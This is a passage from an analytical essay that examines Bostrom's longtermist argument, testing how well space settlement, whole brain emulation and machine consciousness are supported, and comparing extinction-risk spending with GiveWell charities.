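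The history of rockets shows that this can work. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an equation that relates a rocket's gain in speed to the speed of its exhaust and the share of its mass that is fuel. With no precedents to go on, he used this physics to argue that rockets could reach space, 54 years before the first satellite.

We can't use exploratory engineering to predict when a device will arrive, what it will cost or whether anyone will want it. It may not even show that engineers can get from today's tools to the tools the design requires. In Drexler's own field of nanotechnology, for example, the most fruitful research has produced materials such as carbon nanotubes for use in circuits, textiles and cosmetics, according to King and colleagues. They allow that his general idea may still prove correct. But people who prepared for his machines in 1986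 would have learned little about the industry that actually developed.

In the ten-million-year argument, physics supports the value of T very well, because astronomers know how long stars burn. Physics can also put an upper limit on how many operations per second a star could power. But it can't show that those operations would produce a mind with experiences, even if every machine in Bostrom's estimate would work exactly as described.

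Physics can also correct the calculation. *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough 2025), an account of the institute Bostrom ran at Oxford, cites his estimate that the expansion of the universe puts three more galaxies beyond our reach every year, which the simple version above leaves out. A ten-million-year delay would therefore lose us 30 million galaxies. If only three billion were within reach at the start, that loss would cancel the benefit of the percentage point. The delay is worth it only if the number within reach is well above three billion, which astronomers would have to establish.

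### Is the distant future easier to predict?

Bostrom goes further than Drexler. He thinks we can sometimes say what *will* happen in the distant future, and that this may be easier than predicting the next few decades. He compares humanity to a traveller. We may not know where she will be an hour after setting out, but still be confident that she will have arrived after five hours.

Khatchadourian reports another of his examples. If history started again, the industrial revolution might happen at another time or place, or innovation might be gradual over several centuries instead. It would be very hard to say what people would have invented by a given date. After a hundred thousand years, though, it is easier to believe that they would have invented all the same things.

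Bostrom conjectures that if efforts to develop science and technology do not effectively cease, humanity will obtain all the important basic capabilities that any possible technology could provide. He calls this general claim the Technological Completion Conjecture. The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* gives a broader version, covering every capability the laws of physics allow. Bostrom's version is easier to defend, since nobody would expect humanity to build every possible machine, but he has to say which capabilities are important and basic.

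A reasonable argument supports the conjecture. People need to discover a thing only once, provided they keep the knowledge, and over a very long time they can make an enormous number of attempts. Bostrom asks sceptics whether they think a technology is impossible or only a long way off, and anyone who rejects the conjecture should answer that question. Someone who doubts that engineers will build the technology in fifty years may be less sure about two hundred years, or ten thousand. Much of the scepticism in the history of AI was about when advances would come.

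The same essay shows why precise forecasts call for caution. Bostrom writes that if the world economy keeps growing as it has over the last half century, the world will be seven times richer by 2050 and almost fifty times richer by 2100. He also puts growth over the previous three decades at about 3 per cent a year. Continued from 2007, that rate would make the world about 3.6 times richer by 2050 and 16 times richer by 2100. Both calculations give a much richer world, but their results for 2100 differ by a factor of three. Bostrom may well be right about the direction of change and still be unable to say how much or how soon. In the longer version of the essay, he says that predictability is a matter of degree and varies across aspects of the future.

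The conjecture applies only if technological development continues, which becomes less likely over longer periods. Suppose that in each century there is a 1 per cent chance that development ends for good, through extinction or for some other reason. The chance that it continues for a hundred thousand years is then 0.99^1000, or about 0.004 per cent. So unless the danger falls, development is very unlikely to continue for long enough to make the inventions as likely as the conjecture suggests.

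People might also decide to end development. Bostrom notes that in the past, when one country chose policies that stopped growth, others kept growing and could eventually invade it or force it to reform. A single world government would have no such competitors and might hold technology at the same level indefinitely.

Humanity may obtain a capability and not use it. Astronauts last walked on the Moon in December 1972, and more than fifty years then passed without anyone returning, although engineers knew how to get there. The conjecture says that we will be *able* to settle space if we keep trying to develop technology, but Bostrom's totals also require people to settle it in vast numbers and create good lives there. The traveller is predictable because she wants to reach her destination, whereas humanity has not agreed on a destination.

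The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* similarly objects to technological determinism, by which it means predicting a technology's effects from its internal properties alone, because those effects also depend on the societies that adopt it. A defender of Bostrom could answer that settlement doesn't need everyone's agreement, since one determined group with self-replicating probes might be enough. This is a fair reply, because settlement is more probable if it needs only one group than if the whole species has to agree. But the defender still has to assume that such a group will exist, that it will have the resources to try and that nobody will stop it. These are predictions about people, and a long period of time doesn't obviously make them easier.

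### What the defence permits

Bostrom told Khatchadourian that he dislikes science fiction and has never been keen on stories that just present "wow" ideas. He thinks it matters whether we can find "some sufficient reason for updating our credence function", not whether we can think of something radical. A credence function is the set of probabilities a person gives to different claims, and updating it means changing those probabilities in response to evidence or argument.

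This is a good test, and stricter than the one some of his defenders apply. The dragon fable gives no reason to think that a cure for ageing is more likely, but exploratory engineering gives a reason to think that a device is possible. The Technological Completion Conjecture, to the extent that it is credible, gives some reason to expect that people will eventually have the device.

The premises of the ten-million-year argument need different kinds of support:

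| Premise | What could support it |
|---|---|
| Later lives count as much as earlier ones | Moral argument |
| The resources of space will last for billions of years | Physics |
| If humanity survives, people will settle space and live good lives there | A forecast about technology and people |
| Going more slowly would cut the risk by one percentage point | Evidence about particular hazards and policies |
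| Nothing else destroys humanity during the delay | A forecast about other hazards |

The last premise is very hard to satisfy if we take the ten million years literally, because even a one-in-a-billion annual chance of extinction adds up to about one percentage point over that time, which would cancel the gain. But nobody is proposing to wait that long. If the delay is ten years and the annual chance of extinction from other causes is one in ten thousand, the delay adds about a tenth of a percentage point of risk, so a policy that removes a whole percentage point is still well worth it. Safety before speed is a sound rule for someone on the total view who expects a long future, provided that slowing down makes humanity safer.

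If humanity never settles space, we can ask the same question about delaying a better way of life on Earth. If people would enjoy it for the billion years that Parfit allowed, one percentage point is again worth a delay of at least ten million years. With Tarsney's 500 million years, it is worth at least five million. The delay would also be a smaller loss than before, because people would be living on Earth in the meantime. If their lives were half as good as the later ones, the acceptable delay would double.

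The rule depends on humanity lasting, not on space settlement or software minds. T has to be how long people will actually be here, which may be much shorter than how long the planet could support them. If they would last only another thousand years, reducing existential risk by one percentage point could be worth as little as ten years' delay. A decade's pause in a dangerous technology would then be a close decision, and the total view alone wouldn't settle it.

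Ranking causes is harder still. In the comparison between safety and speed, r cancelled because both are ways of helping the same future people. When a donor compares safety work with treating malaria, the future people are on one side only, so r doesn't cancel. The donor has to know how many people there might be, how likely such a future is and how much a given sum would reduce the risk. Bostrom addresses the second question by giving the 10^52 figure a 1 per cent chance of being right, but someone could accept every conceptual point in *Astronomical Waste* without having any reason to believe that estimate.

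Bostrom seems to feel this uncertainty more than he used to. He told Ough that the things we don't yet know might "radically change the bottom line." Someone trying to understand their own values can tolerate that, because comparing safety with speed is just as instructive if no one ever settles the stars. But a donor who chose safety work over malaria treatment only because of the 10^52 lives would have made a mistake if those lives were never possible.

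## How well supported are space settlement and software minds?

Bostrom's larger totals depend on enormous numbers of people, or other minds, living beyond Earth. The largest also depends on computers that can have experiences. Some of the claims behind these totals follow from well-tested physics, engineers or biologists have demonstrated others, and the rest are assumptions. The mix differs between space settlement and software minds.

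### From Mercury to other galaxies

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, describe step by step how humanity could send machines to every galaxy within reach. They use Drexler's exploratory engineering, and also assume that humans will eventually be able to do, under their own control, anything that happens in nature, and that people can automate any task that anyone can perform. Since bacteria copy themselves, Armstrong and Sandberg expect that we will one day build machines that do the same.

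The plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power mining machines and electromagnetic launchers that throw material into space. Factories there turn it into mirrors and generators, which beam power back to Mercury and speed up the mining. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight becomes usable power, that a tenth of this power goes into lifting material, that half the planet is suitable for collectors, and that each batch takes five years to process and put in place. Under these assumptions, growth is exponential, and the machines use up the whole planet in 31 years, most of it in the last four. They leave a "Dyson swarm", a cloud of separate collectors that surrounds the Sun and captures most of its light.

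The swarm powers the launch of the probes. Each probe carries a replicator, a machine that can land on an asteroid and build copies of itself and much else. The paper assumes the replicator weighs 30 grams, partly because an acorn weighs about a gram and can build an oak. Its upper limit is 500 tonnes, from a design published in 1980. Fixed launchers give the probe its speed, so it needs a rocket only to slow down at the other end. Even so, stopping a 30-gram replicator from 80 per cent of light speed takes a fusion-powered probe of about 15 tonnes, nearly all fuel.

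The six hours in the title are the launch time for this fusion version. Probes travelling at 80 per cent of light speed can reach about 760 million galaxies, and sending two to each takes 1.5 billion probes. Each probe needs about 9 × 10^20 joules, for a total of 1.4 × 10^30 joules. The Sun gives out 3.8 × 10^26 joules per second. If the swarm captures a third of that and the launchers pass on half of what they receive, the probes get about 6.3 × 10^25 joules per second, and the launch takes about 21,600 seconds, or six hours. With 500-tonne replicators it would take 11,400 years, which is still very short compared with the life of a star.

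Nobody has carried out any of these steps, though most have some partial precedent:

| Step | Closest precedent | What nobody has done |
|---|---|---|
| Take Mercury apart | Spacecraft have orbited the planet | Land there intact, mine or manufacture |
| Build the swarm | Solar panels power satellites and space stations | Make collectors from material mined in space |
| Build a replicator | Bacteria and seeds copy themselves | Build a machine that copies itself from raw rock |
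| Launch at 50 to 99 per cent of light speed | The Parker Solar Probe reached about 0.06 per cent as it fell towards the Sun | Come within a factor of several hundred of the speed needed |
| Coast for billions of years | The Voyager probes have worked for more than forty | Build anything meant to last even a thousandth as long |
| Stop with a nuclear or antimatter rocket | Engineers have tested fission-heated rockets on the ground | Fly a rocket with anything like the required efficiency |

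Armstrong and Sandberg say that most steps have alternatives, so the plan does not fail just because one design does. This partly answers the worry that a detailed story is improbable because every detail has to come true. This answer works well for the rockets, since a probe might instead brake against the magnetic field of the galaxy it is entering. It works less well for the replicator, because the swarm and the settlement of each new galaxy both depend on machines that can build more machines without human help.

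"Eternity in Six Hours" describes its assumptions about rocket efficiency and intergalactic dust as the weakest parts of its probe design. At 99 per cent of light speed, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram would hit a probe with the energy of a grenade. By the paper's calculation, about 31 probes would have to be sent to each of the most distant galaxies for one to arrive, and the design allows 40 to be safe. But the number needed rises exponentially with the amount of dust, so ten times as much dust would require about 700 trillion probes per galaxy.

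Slower probes can survive larger grains, but they are much heavier. The calculation gives every probe a cross-section of one square centimetre while it coasts, so a fifteen-tonne probe as dense as water would be 150 kilometres long. A thicker probe would probably need a shield. Armstrong and Sandberg mention some possible shields but leave them out of the calculation, so the six-hour figure is less conservative than it looks.

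These difficulties mostly concern other galaxies. Trips within the Milky Way are shorter and can be slower, and it has about 250 billion stars.

A more basic limit is that the probes carry no people. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that a gram of diamond could in principle store all the world's data and a description of every brain in Britain, which would be useful if the settlers were software minds. Biological settlers would have to travel in ships weighing thousands of tonnes, or machines would have to grow and raise them at the destination. *Eternity in six hours* is therefore a fairly good argument that machines could spread through the galaxy, but experience in space is more useful for judging whether people could live there.

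### Living beyond Earth

By April 2026, 781 people had flown in space, according to the website Who Is In Space. Ten were in orbit that September, all on two stations a few hundred kilometres above the ground. The four astronauts of Artemis II set the record for distance from Earth, 406,770 kilometres, when they flew around the Moon in April 2026, according to Universe Today's *The World Welcomes the Crew of Artemis II Home!* (2026). The nearest star after the Sun is about a hundred million times farther away.

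The next steps are modest by comparison. NASA (2026) plans to test lunar landers in Earth orbit in 2027 and to land astronauts on the Moon in 2028, which would be the first crewed landing since 1972. In MeriTalk's *NASA Targets Artemis III Launch Next Year* (2026), a NASA official says the goal is a long-term human presence there in the mid-2030s. China aims to land a crew on the Moon by 2030.

Getting large loads into space is becoming easier. On 14 November 2026, SpaceX used the arms of its launch tower to catch the upper stage of its Starship rocket after the stage had orbited the Earth 14 times, according to The Vanguard USA's *SpaceX Catches Starship Upper Stage From Orbit on Flight 15* (2026). The company had already caught three boosters, but it lost the booster on this flight. A reusable rocket could make launches far cheaper. To reach the Moon, however, Starship must refuel in orbit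 from a series of tankers, which SpaceX had not yet demonstrated. American government auditors found in March 2026 that the company had made limited progress on the technology, according to TRT Haber's *NASA Artemis III görevinin yeni astronotlarını açıkladı* (2026).

Settlement also requires people to stay healthy without constant deliveries. The longest single stay in space is still the 437 days Russian cosmonaut Valeri Polyakov spent on Mir in 1994 and 1995, according to Yeni Şafak's *Uzay tarihinde bir ilk*. The Chinese astronaut Zhu Yangzhu is attempting a year on the Tiangong station, where researchers are studying how his body copes with weightlessness and radiation. He had completed six months when the mission's managers announced the extension, according to People's Daily's *Chinese astronaut to carry out year-long in-orbit stay experiment* (2026). Known effects of long stays include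 loss of bone and muscle, poor sleep and psychological fatigue.

The Tiangong space station makes oxygen from water, removes carbon dioxide and recycles urine, which reduces but does not end its need for supplies from Earth. It briefly holds six people instead of three when crews change. Before the November 2026 change, the astronauts had to prepare the air system, toilets and galley for the extra load, according to Global Times' *Shenzhou-23 crew prepares for ‘space rendezvous’ as Shenzhou-24 mission nears launch*. A settlement would have to absorb new arrivals without that kind of preparation and also grow its own food.

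Kelly and Zach Weinersmith (2023) examined these problems in *A City on Mars*. They began as enthusiasts for settlement but came to think that its advocates had skipped most of the difficult parts. Reproduction is probably the largest problem. Nobody has conceived or given birth in space, spent more than about three days at a time in the Moon's gravity (a sixth of Earth's), or spent any time in Mars's gravity (a little over a third of Earth's). So we do not know whether a pregnancy would go normally there or whether a child's bones would develop properly, and it would be hard to find out ethically. Earth's magnetic field also shields space stations from much of the radiation that would reach settlers on Mars.

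The best-known attempt at a closed habitat was Biosphere 2, a glass complex in Arizona that covered more than a hectare and had its own farm. Eight people sealed themselves inside in 1991 and stayed for two years. They were often hungry. Soil microbes used up oxygen faster than the plants replaced it, and the managers eventually had to pump more in. These problems arose even though the crew had normal gravity and could get help from outside.

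The law is unsettled too. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming sovereignty over the Moon or a planet, but leaves unclear what private settlers may own or extract. The Weinersmiths worry that a rush for the best sites would cause conflict between states. They recommend researching reproduction and closed ecosystems for decades before anyone settles, and then settling on a large scale.

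Settlement may still be possible. Settlers could live under several metres of soil to block radiation, and a large rotating habitat would press people against its floor much as gravity does. The Weinersmiths' objections mainly concern the next few decades, while Bostrom's totals allow millions of years. But nobody has built such habitats or the probes, although physics permits both. Healthy human reproduction away from Earth has even weaker support, because it depends on biology that nobody has been able to test.

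### Does the empty sky count against settlement?

If settling the galaxy is feasible, we might expect another civilization to have done it already. Physicists call the absence of any sign of this the Fermi paradox, after Enrico Fermi, who asked in 1950 where everybody was. Estimates of the time needed to spread across the galaxy range from one million to 100 million years, according to *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009), which is far less than the roughly ten-billion-year age of the galaxy's disk.

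Armstrong and Sandberg make the puzzle harder. If civilisations can cross between galaxies, we should see visitors from other galaxies as well as our own. Travellers who set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us from about 2.6 million galaxies. At 99 per cent of light speed, with a start five billion years ago, they could have come from 388 million. One possible explanation Armstrong and Sandberg consider is that some fundamental limit prevents machines from travelling that far or working for that long. If so, Bostrom's larger totals are impossible.

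The lack of any sign of other civilisations should lower our confidence in settlement more if we thought civilisations were common. Suppose someone gives settlement a 50 per cent chance of being feasible and thinks, independently, that there is a 50 per cent chance that another civilisation arose early enough and near enough to reach us. Suppose also that we would have noticed such a civilisation if settlement were feasible. Seeing none rules out the case in which both are true, so the probability that settlement is feasible falls from 50 to 33 per cent. If the initial chance of such a civilisation was only 10 per cent, the probability falls only to about 47 per cent.

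Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that we should always have taken seriously the possibility that we are alone. People usually estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying best guesses, such as the share of stars with planets and the chance that life begins on a planet. This hides how uncertain some of the guesses are, so a large result makes an empty galaxy look almost impossible. Suppose the chance of producing a civilisation is the same for every star, and is equally likely to be one in a billion or one in a hundred trillion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, we should expect 100 civilisations in the first case and a thousandth of one in the second. The average is about 50, yet there is about an even chance that the galaxy has none.

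Scientists know so little about how life begins that their uncertainty covers many powers of ten. Sandberg and his co-authors conclude that it was never unlikely that we would be alone in the Milky Way, or even in the observable universe. This also greatly weakens the paradox that Sandberg had helped to sharpen five years earlier. Adding millions of galaxies means that civilisations must be much rarer than people supposed, but reasonable estimates already included such rarity.

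*The Sustainability Solution* offers a different explanation, that civilisations cannot keep growing exponentially and so never fill a galaxy. If it is right, humanity would probably face the same limit. But to explain the empty sky, the limit would have to apply to almost every civilisation, and to every group within each one that wanted to leave. Armstrong and Sandberg's design also doesn't need exponential growth to continue indefinitely. Replicators that reach a new galaxy take planets apart and build another swarm, as at Mercury, but two or three generations are enough to reach nearly every star. On balance, the empty sky is some evidence against settlement, though not much for anyone who already thought intelligent life might be extremely rare.

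### Copying a brain

Whole brain emulation is the better-studied route to software minds. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap based on a workshop in Oxford, divides the task into three parts. Scanning means preserving a brain, cutting it into extremely thin slices and imaging them in enough detail to follow every connection. Interpretation means using software to turn the images into a model by tracing each neuron from slice to slice, finding its connections (the synapses) and estimating the strength of each one. Simulation means running the model fast enough on a computer, along with at least a simple body and surroundings for it to interact with.

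Sandberg later treated such requirements as conditions that must all be met, including a scanner that can handle a human brain and a project rich enough to buy the computers. The slowest condition therefore sets the date. Computing power may no longer be the slowest. The roadmap estimates that a human brain would need about 10^18 operations per second if each neuron is a simple unit that either fires or doesn't, and the largest supercomputers now reach that speed. A model that follows electrical activity along each neuron's branches would need about 10^22. (Bostrom assumed 10^17. If 10^22 is right, each star would support a hundred thousand times fewer minds than he estimated.)

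Interpretation and scanning have improved a great deal since 2008. Biologists call a complete wiring map of a nervous system a connectome, and the maps have grown quickly:

| Animal | Neurons in the brain or nervous system | State of the map |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Complete since 1986 |
| Adult fruit fly | About 139,000 | Whole brain, published in 2024 |
| Zebrafish larva | About 140,000 | Draft, with people correcting errors |
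| Mouse | About 70 million | A cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 84,000 neurons, published in 2025 |
| Human | About 86 billion | A cubic millimetre of cortex with about 57,000 cells of all kinds, published in 2024 |

Researchers spent many years correcting the fly map after the imaging and are still correcting the zebrafish map, although the two animals look nearly equal in the table. Janelia, a research campus in Virginia, described its zebrafish map as incomplete and expected corrections to take about 35 person-years.

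A mouse brain has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly brain. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, reports a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and occupy 20 electron microscopes for about five years. The estimate adds $7–21 billion for checking the software's neuron traces by hand, so human labour would make up more than nine-tenths of the total. Better software could reduce that labour. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) puts the cost of mapping at about $16,000 per neuron in 1986 and projects about $1 by 2030. At $1 per neuron, mapping a human brain would still cost about $86 billion.

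Researchers have also begun to simulate brains from these maps. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the fruit fly's connectome into a working model. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to neurons that control feeding. Experiments on real flies confirmed many of the model's predictions, showing that the wiring alone determines much of what the circuit does. *Notable progress has been made in whole brain emulation*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, calls the model a huge technical achievement but notes that it used very simple neurons and had no body.

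The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says that supercomputers can now run simplified models on the scale of a mammal's brain. These models simulate a typical brain. An emulation has to copy the connections of a particular brain, which these models can't do because no one has a complete map of any individual mammal's brain.

### What a wiring map leaves out

The roundworm is the best test of how much a connectome explains, because biologists have had a map of its wiring for forty years. It has only 302 neurons, and a cheap laptop has more than enough power to simulate them. Yet The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026) proposes it for a first real attempt at a bottom-up model of a whole brain. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, says there is no validated working model of any brain, even one with a few hundred neurons.

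A wiring map shows which neurons connect to which. It gives only indirect evidence of how strong each connection is, and it may not show whether a signal excites or inhibits the cell that receives it. Brains also use chemicals that drift between cells and change how whole circuits behave, so the same wiring can produce different behaviour in a hungry animal and a fed one. Connections change as the animal learns, but a map of dead tissue records them at a single moment and doesn't show the rules by which they change. An emulation without those rules might behave like the original at first but fail to form new memories.

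*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* separates scanning a particular brain from "functionalization", roughly the problem of making the scan run as the brain did. Researchers might need to do most of the work on functionalization only once, by measuring how each type of neuron behaves and applying the results to many scans. Those measurements have to come from living animals, which is why *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* lists recording brain activity as a core requirement, alongside mapping the wiring and building the model.

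Recording brain activity lags behind mapping brains. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) states that nobody has recorded any animal's whole brain at the level of single neurons, and that the main obstacle is now data rather than computers or algorithms. The report nevertheless describes faithful emulation of animals with fewer than a million neurons as increasingly plausible, perhaps within ten years, for a few hundred million dollars.

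That seems a reasonable forecast, but the worm should make us cautious. A defender can fairly say that the worm work had little funding and that good tools for recording the worm's neurons are recent. But we can't be sure which details matter until someone produces an emulation that predicts how an individual worm or fly will behave in situations that weren't used to build it. If they include the chemistry inside each cell, a human emulation would need a far better scan and a far more powerful computer than current plans allow for. We know of no physical reason why it would be impossible, since brains are physical objects of limited size, but so far researchers have only a set of parts and some partial success with a fly.

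### Could a computer have experiences?

Even a perfect emulation would show only that a computer can behave as a brain does. Bostrom's largest total also depends on emulated people having experiences, because a life without experiences adds no well-being.

Functionalists think software could have a mind, because they define a mental state by what it does. Pain, for example, is the state that injury tends to cause and that makes us wince, complain and avoid whatever hurt us. If that is all there is to pain, it doesn't matter whether neurons or silicon chips produce it. The philosopher David Chalmers supports this view with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to signals in exactly the same way. The person behaves as before and says at every stage that the sky looks as blue as ever. If the experience were fading, this person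 would be thinking clearly and yet be badly wrong about their own mind, which Chalmers finds very hard to believe.

The thought experiment assumes that a chip can do everything relevant that a neuron does, which defenders of biological views deny or doubt. John Searle pointed out that a computer simulation of digestion doesn't digest anything, and argued that brains likewise produce consciousness through their particular biology. The neuroscientist Anil Seth suggests that experience arises from the way a body regulates itself to stay alive, which a program doesn't need to do.

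A functionalist can answer that simulating some processes actually carries them out. A simulated pocket calculator really does add, even though a simulated storm gets nobody wet. The dispute is about whether experience is like addition in this respect, and neither side has an experiment that would settle it.

Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory gives a different reason for doubt. On this theory, consciousness depends on how the physical parts of a system affect one another, not on the program it runs. An ordinary digital computer would therefore have almost no conscious experience, even while running a perfect emulation of a person. A machine wired like a brain might be conscious, so someone who accepts the theory can believe in artificial minds and still reject Bostrom's estimate of 10^52 lives. Those lives would be programs running on efficient general-purpose computers.

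Researchers have looked inside AI systems for signs of consciousness. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues (2023) used several scientific theories of consciousness to list features that a conscious system should have. They assumed functionalism as a working hypothesis. They concluded that no AI system of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but that there were no obvious technical barriers to building a system with the listed features.

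One of the theories, global workspace theory, compares the mind to a set of specialists who work separately and mostly without awareness. They compete for access to a small shared workspace, and whatever gets in is broadcast to all of them, so we can remember it, talk about it and use it in planning. On this theory, being conscious of something is the same as having it in the workspace.

In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues reported evidence of a "global workspace" in language models, the kind of AI system that produces text. The finding matters because it concerns how a model handles information internally, and a model's statements about its feelings are poor evidence that it has any. A language model learns from a great deal of human writing about feelings, so it would probably produce similar sentences whether or not it had feelings.

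But finding a workspace in a model would not by itself show that the model has experiences. The philosopher Ned Block distinguishes between a system having information it can use in reasoning and speech, and there being something it is like to be that system. A workspace is direct evidence only of the first. To infer the second, we also need global workspace theory to be true, and to be true of machines. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that having a workspace is enough for experience. Given proof that a model has one, they would put the chance that it is conscious at 30 per cent, plus whatever chance they give to other theories on which it might be. Searle and Tononi could accept the proof without changing their views.

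An emulation would be a stronger candidate for consciousness than a language model. It would share the brain's organisation in every respect that functionalists care about, so they wouldn't need to agree on which of their theories is right. It would also report experiences for the same reasons the original person did, at least in terms of how its parts interact. This still wouldn't persuade someone who thinks consciousness needs living tissue. Whether computers can have experiences is harder to settle than the engineering questions, because nobody knows what observation would answer it, and building better emulations may not help.

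### Could AI shorten the wait?

Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that advanced AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress in about a decade. Once AI systems can do the work of human researchers, companies can run very large numbers of them, and research effort could grow far faster than the number of scientists ever has. They think that space settlement and digital minds, among other developments, might then arrive while people alive today are still deciding how to handle them.

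The usual reply is that research involves more than thinking. Someone has to build the equipment and wait for the results. Let s be the share of a project's time that goes on work AI can take over, and let AI do that work k times faster. If everything else takes as long as before, the project as a whole speeds up by

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If thinking takes 80 per cent of a project's time and AI does it a hundred times faster, the whole project goes only about 4.8 times faster. Even with a faster AI, it can't go more than five times faster. Getting a century of progress in a decade would require thinking to take up at least 90 per cent of the time, or physical work to speed up too.

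MacAskill and Moorhouse expect physical work to speed up, since AI systems could design better experiments and control robots that build more robots. This would help some steps much more than others. Imaging a mouse brain takes about a hundred microscope-years on the Wellcome estimate, so a thousand microscopes could do it in five or six weeks. Software might almost completely take over checking the traces, which makes up most of the cost. AI could therefore make brain mapping possible much sooner, although recording from living animals would remain slow.

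Settling Mars is much harder to speed up. Learning whether children born there grow up healthy and have healthy children of their own would take about forty years, however many researchers worked on it. Studies of mice would be faster but would only show the effects on mice. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, the work at Mercury takes 31 years largely because each batch of collectors takes five years to process, so better robots could shorten it considerably. They couldn't shorten the journeys nearly as much. A probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, more than a hundred times faster than anything humans have launched, would need over forty years to reach the nearest star.

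Software minds might also arise without brain scans, if an AI system turned out to be conscious. If functionalism is right, this could happen well before anyone emulates a mouse brain, and people might not notice. But on a biological view, ordinary computers will never be conscious, however capable they become. Faster research would settle many of the open questions about rockets and microscopes, but it might not settle whether AI systems can be conscious.

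Bostrom's totals depend much less on when the technologies arrive than on whether they ever work. The date matters more if humanity is in danger throughout the wait, because people have to survive long enough to build the probes or the emulations.

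## How much of the expected value disappears without these technologies?

Someone who is certain that humanity will never settle space, and that no computer will ever have experiences, must exclude nearly all of the future lives that writers on existential risk count. On the main estimate Greaves and MacAskill use, only one in ten billion would remain. That may still be a great many people, so the number left and the cost of protecting them both matter.

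### Counting the lives

Newberry calculates each estimate by multiplying the number of centuries humanity will last by the number of lives each century can hold. To estimate how long humanity would last if it stayed on Earth, he starts with the risk of natural extinction. Our species has survived for over 200,000 years, which would be surprising if natural hazards were very dangerous, and researchers have inferred that the chance of such hazards wiping us out in any year is probably less than 1 in 87,000. At that rate we could expect at least another 87,000 years. Other mammal species last between one and ten million years, and mass extinctions happen once every 30 to 100 million years. Newberry settles on a million years. For the population, he uses the United Nations projection of about 11 billion people in 2100 and assumes it stays there. Ten thousand centuries with roughly ten billion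 lives in each make 10^14 lives.

He makes no deduction for the dangers we create ourselves. He argues that these dangers could at worst cut the expected million years to zero, whereas better protection could add hundreds of millions. This reasoning is sound for anyone who thinks humanity has a realistic chance of lasting that long, since a 1 per cent chance of lasting 100 million years adds a million years to the expected total. Someone who thinks humanity has almost no chance of lasting that long should use a smaller figure.

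The larger estimates use the same method but assume more available energy. The Sun gives out about two billion times as much power as reaches the Earth, so Newberry multiplies the Earth's population by two billion to estimate how many people could live around the Sun. For software minds, he assumes that each would need about 20 watts, as a human brain does, and that 1 per cent of the available power would go to running them.

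| Future | Centuries × lives per century | Lives | Technology required |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now | | 8 × 10^9 | Neither |
| Earth for a million years | 10^4 × 10^10 | 10^14 | Neither |
| Earth for a billion years (Bostrom) | 10^7 × 10^9 | 10^16 | Neither |
| Earth for a million years, with software minds | 10^4 × 10^14 | 10^18 | Software minds |
| Solar System | 10^8 × 10^19 | 10^27 | Space settlement |
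| Solar System, with software minds | 10^7 × 10^23 | 10^30 | Both |
| Milky Way | 10^11 × 10^25 | 10^36 | Space settlement |
| Milky Way, with software minds | 10^11 × 10^34 | 10^45 | Both |

These figures are very rough. Newberry calculates that a civilisation in the Solar System would last about 25 million centuries, then rounds this up to 10^8 in one row and down to 10^7 in the next. Software minds could multiply the Earth's total by ten thousand even if nobody left the planet (fourth row), so the two technologies need separate arguments.

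In 2021 Greaves and MacAskill used three estimates of the expected number of lives, which also depends on how likely each of these futures is. Their main estimate is 10^24, which they consider a minimum for any reasonable person. A one-in-a-thousand chance of filling the Solar System with biological people would alone produce it. Their low estimate, 10^18, corresponds to a one-in-a-billion chance of the same future. Their restricted estimate, 10^14, gives no weight to space settlement or software minds. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper derives 10^14 differently, from a 0.1 per cent chance that humanity lasts a billion years on Earth with at least ten billion lives per century. So a person can accept the restricted estimate and still think that humanity will probably die out fairly soon.

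Moving from the main estimate to the restricted one removes 99.99999999 per cent of the expected lives. Even a small chance of the larger futures is enough for them to account for nearly all the expected lives. Newberry imagines an extremely conservative reader who gives settlement of the Solar System one chance in 10,000, rules out anything beyond it, and expects software minds to receive a trillionth of humanity's resources. He reports 10^28 expected lives for this reader, which looks like a mistake, because settling the Solar System for certain would give only about 10^27 biological lives. Multiplying his printed inputs gives about 10^23, which is still a billion times the figure for Earth alone, and nearly all of it comes from the one chance in 10,000.

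### What a billion dollars might buy

Suppose that spending $1 billion lowers the probability of human extinction by 0.001 percentage points, or one in 100,000. If we count only the roughly eight billion people now alive, this saves 80,000 lives in expectation, at $12,500 each. If 10^14 lives are at stake, it saves a billion, at $1 each, and if 10^16 are at stake, it saves 100 billion, at one cent each.

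We can compare these prices with figures from GiveWell, a nonprofit that looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) puts the cost of saving a life at $5,500 for mosquito nets, $4,500 for payments that encourage parents to vaccinate their children, $4,000 for seasonal malaria medicine and $3,500 for vitamin A supplements. According to *Help Us Respond to Enormous Global Needs*, GiveWell expects to grant more than $1 billion in 2026, so the sum in the example is realistic. At $5,000 per life, $1 billion would save 200,000 people.

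On these assumptions, neither technology affects what a donor should choose. A donor who cares only about people now alive should buy bed nets, while one who counts the 10^14 future lives should fund extinction prevention, which would be thousands of times cheaper per life saved.

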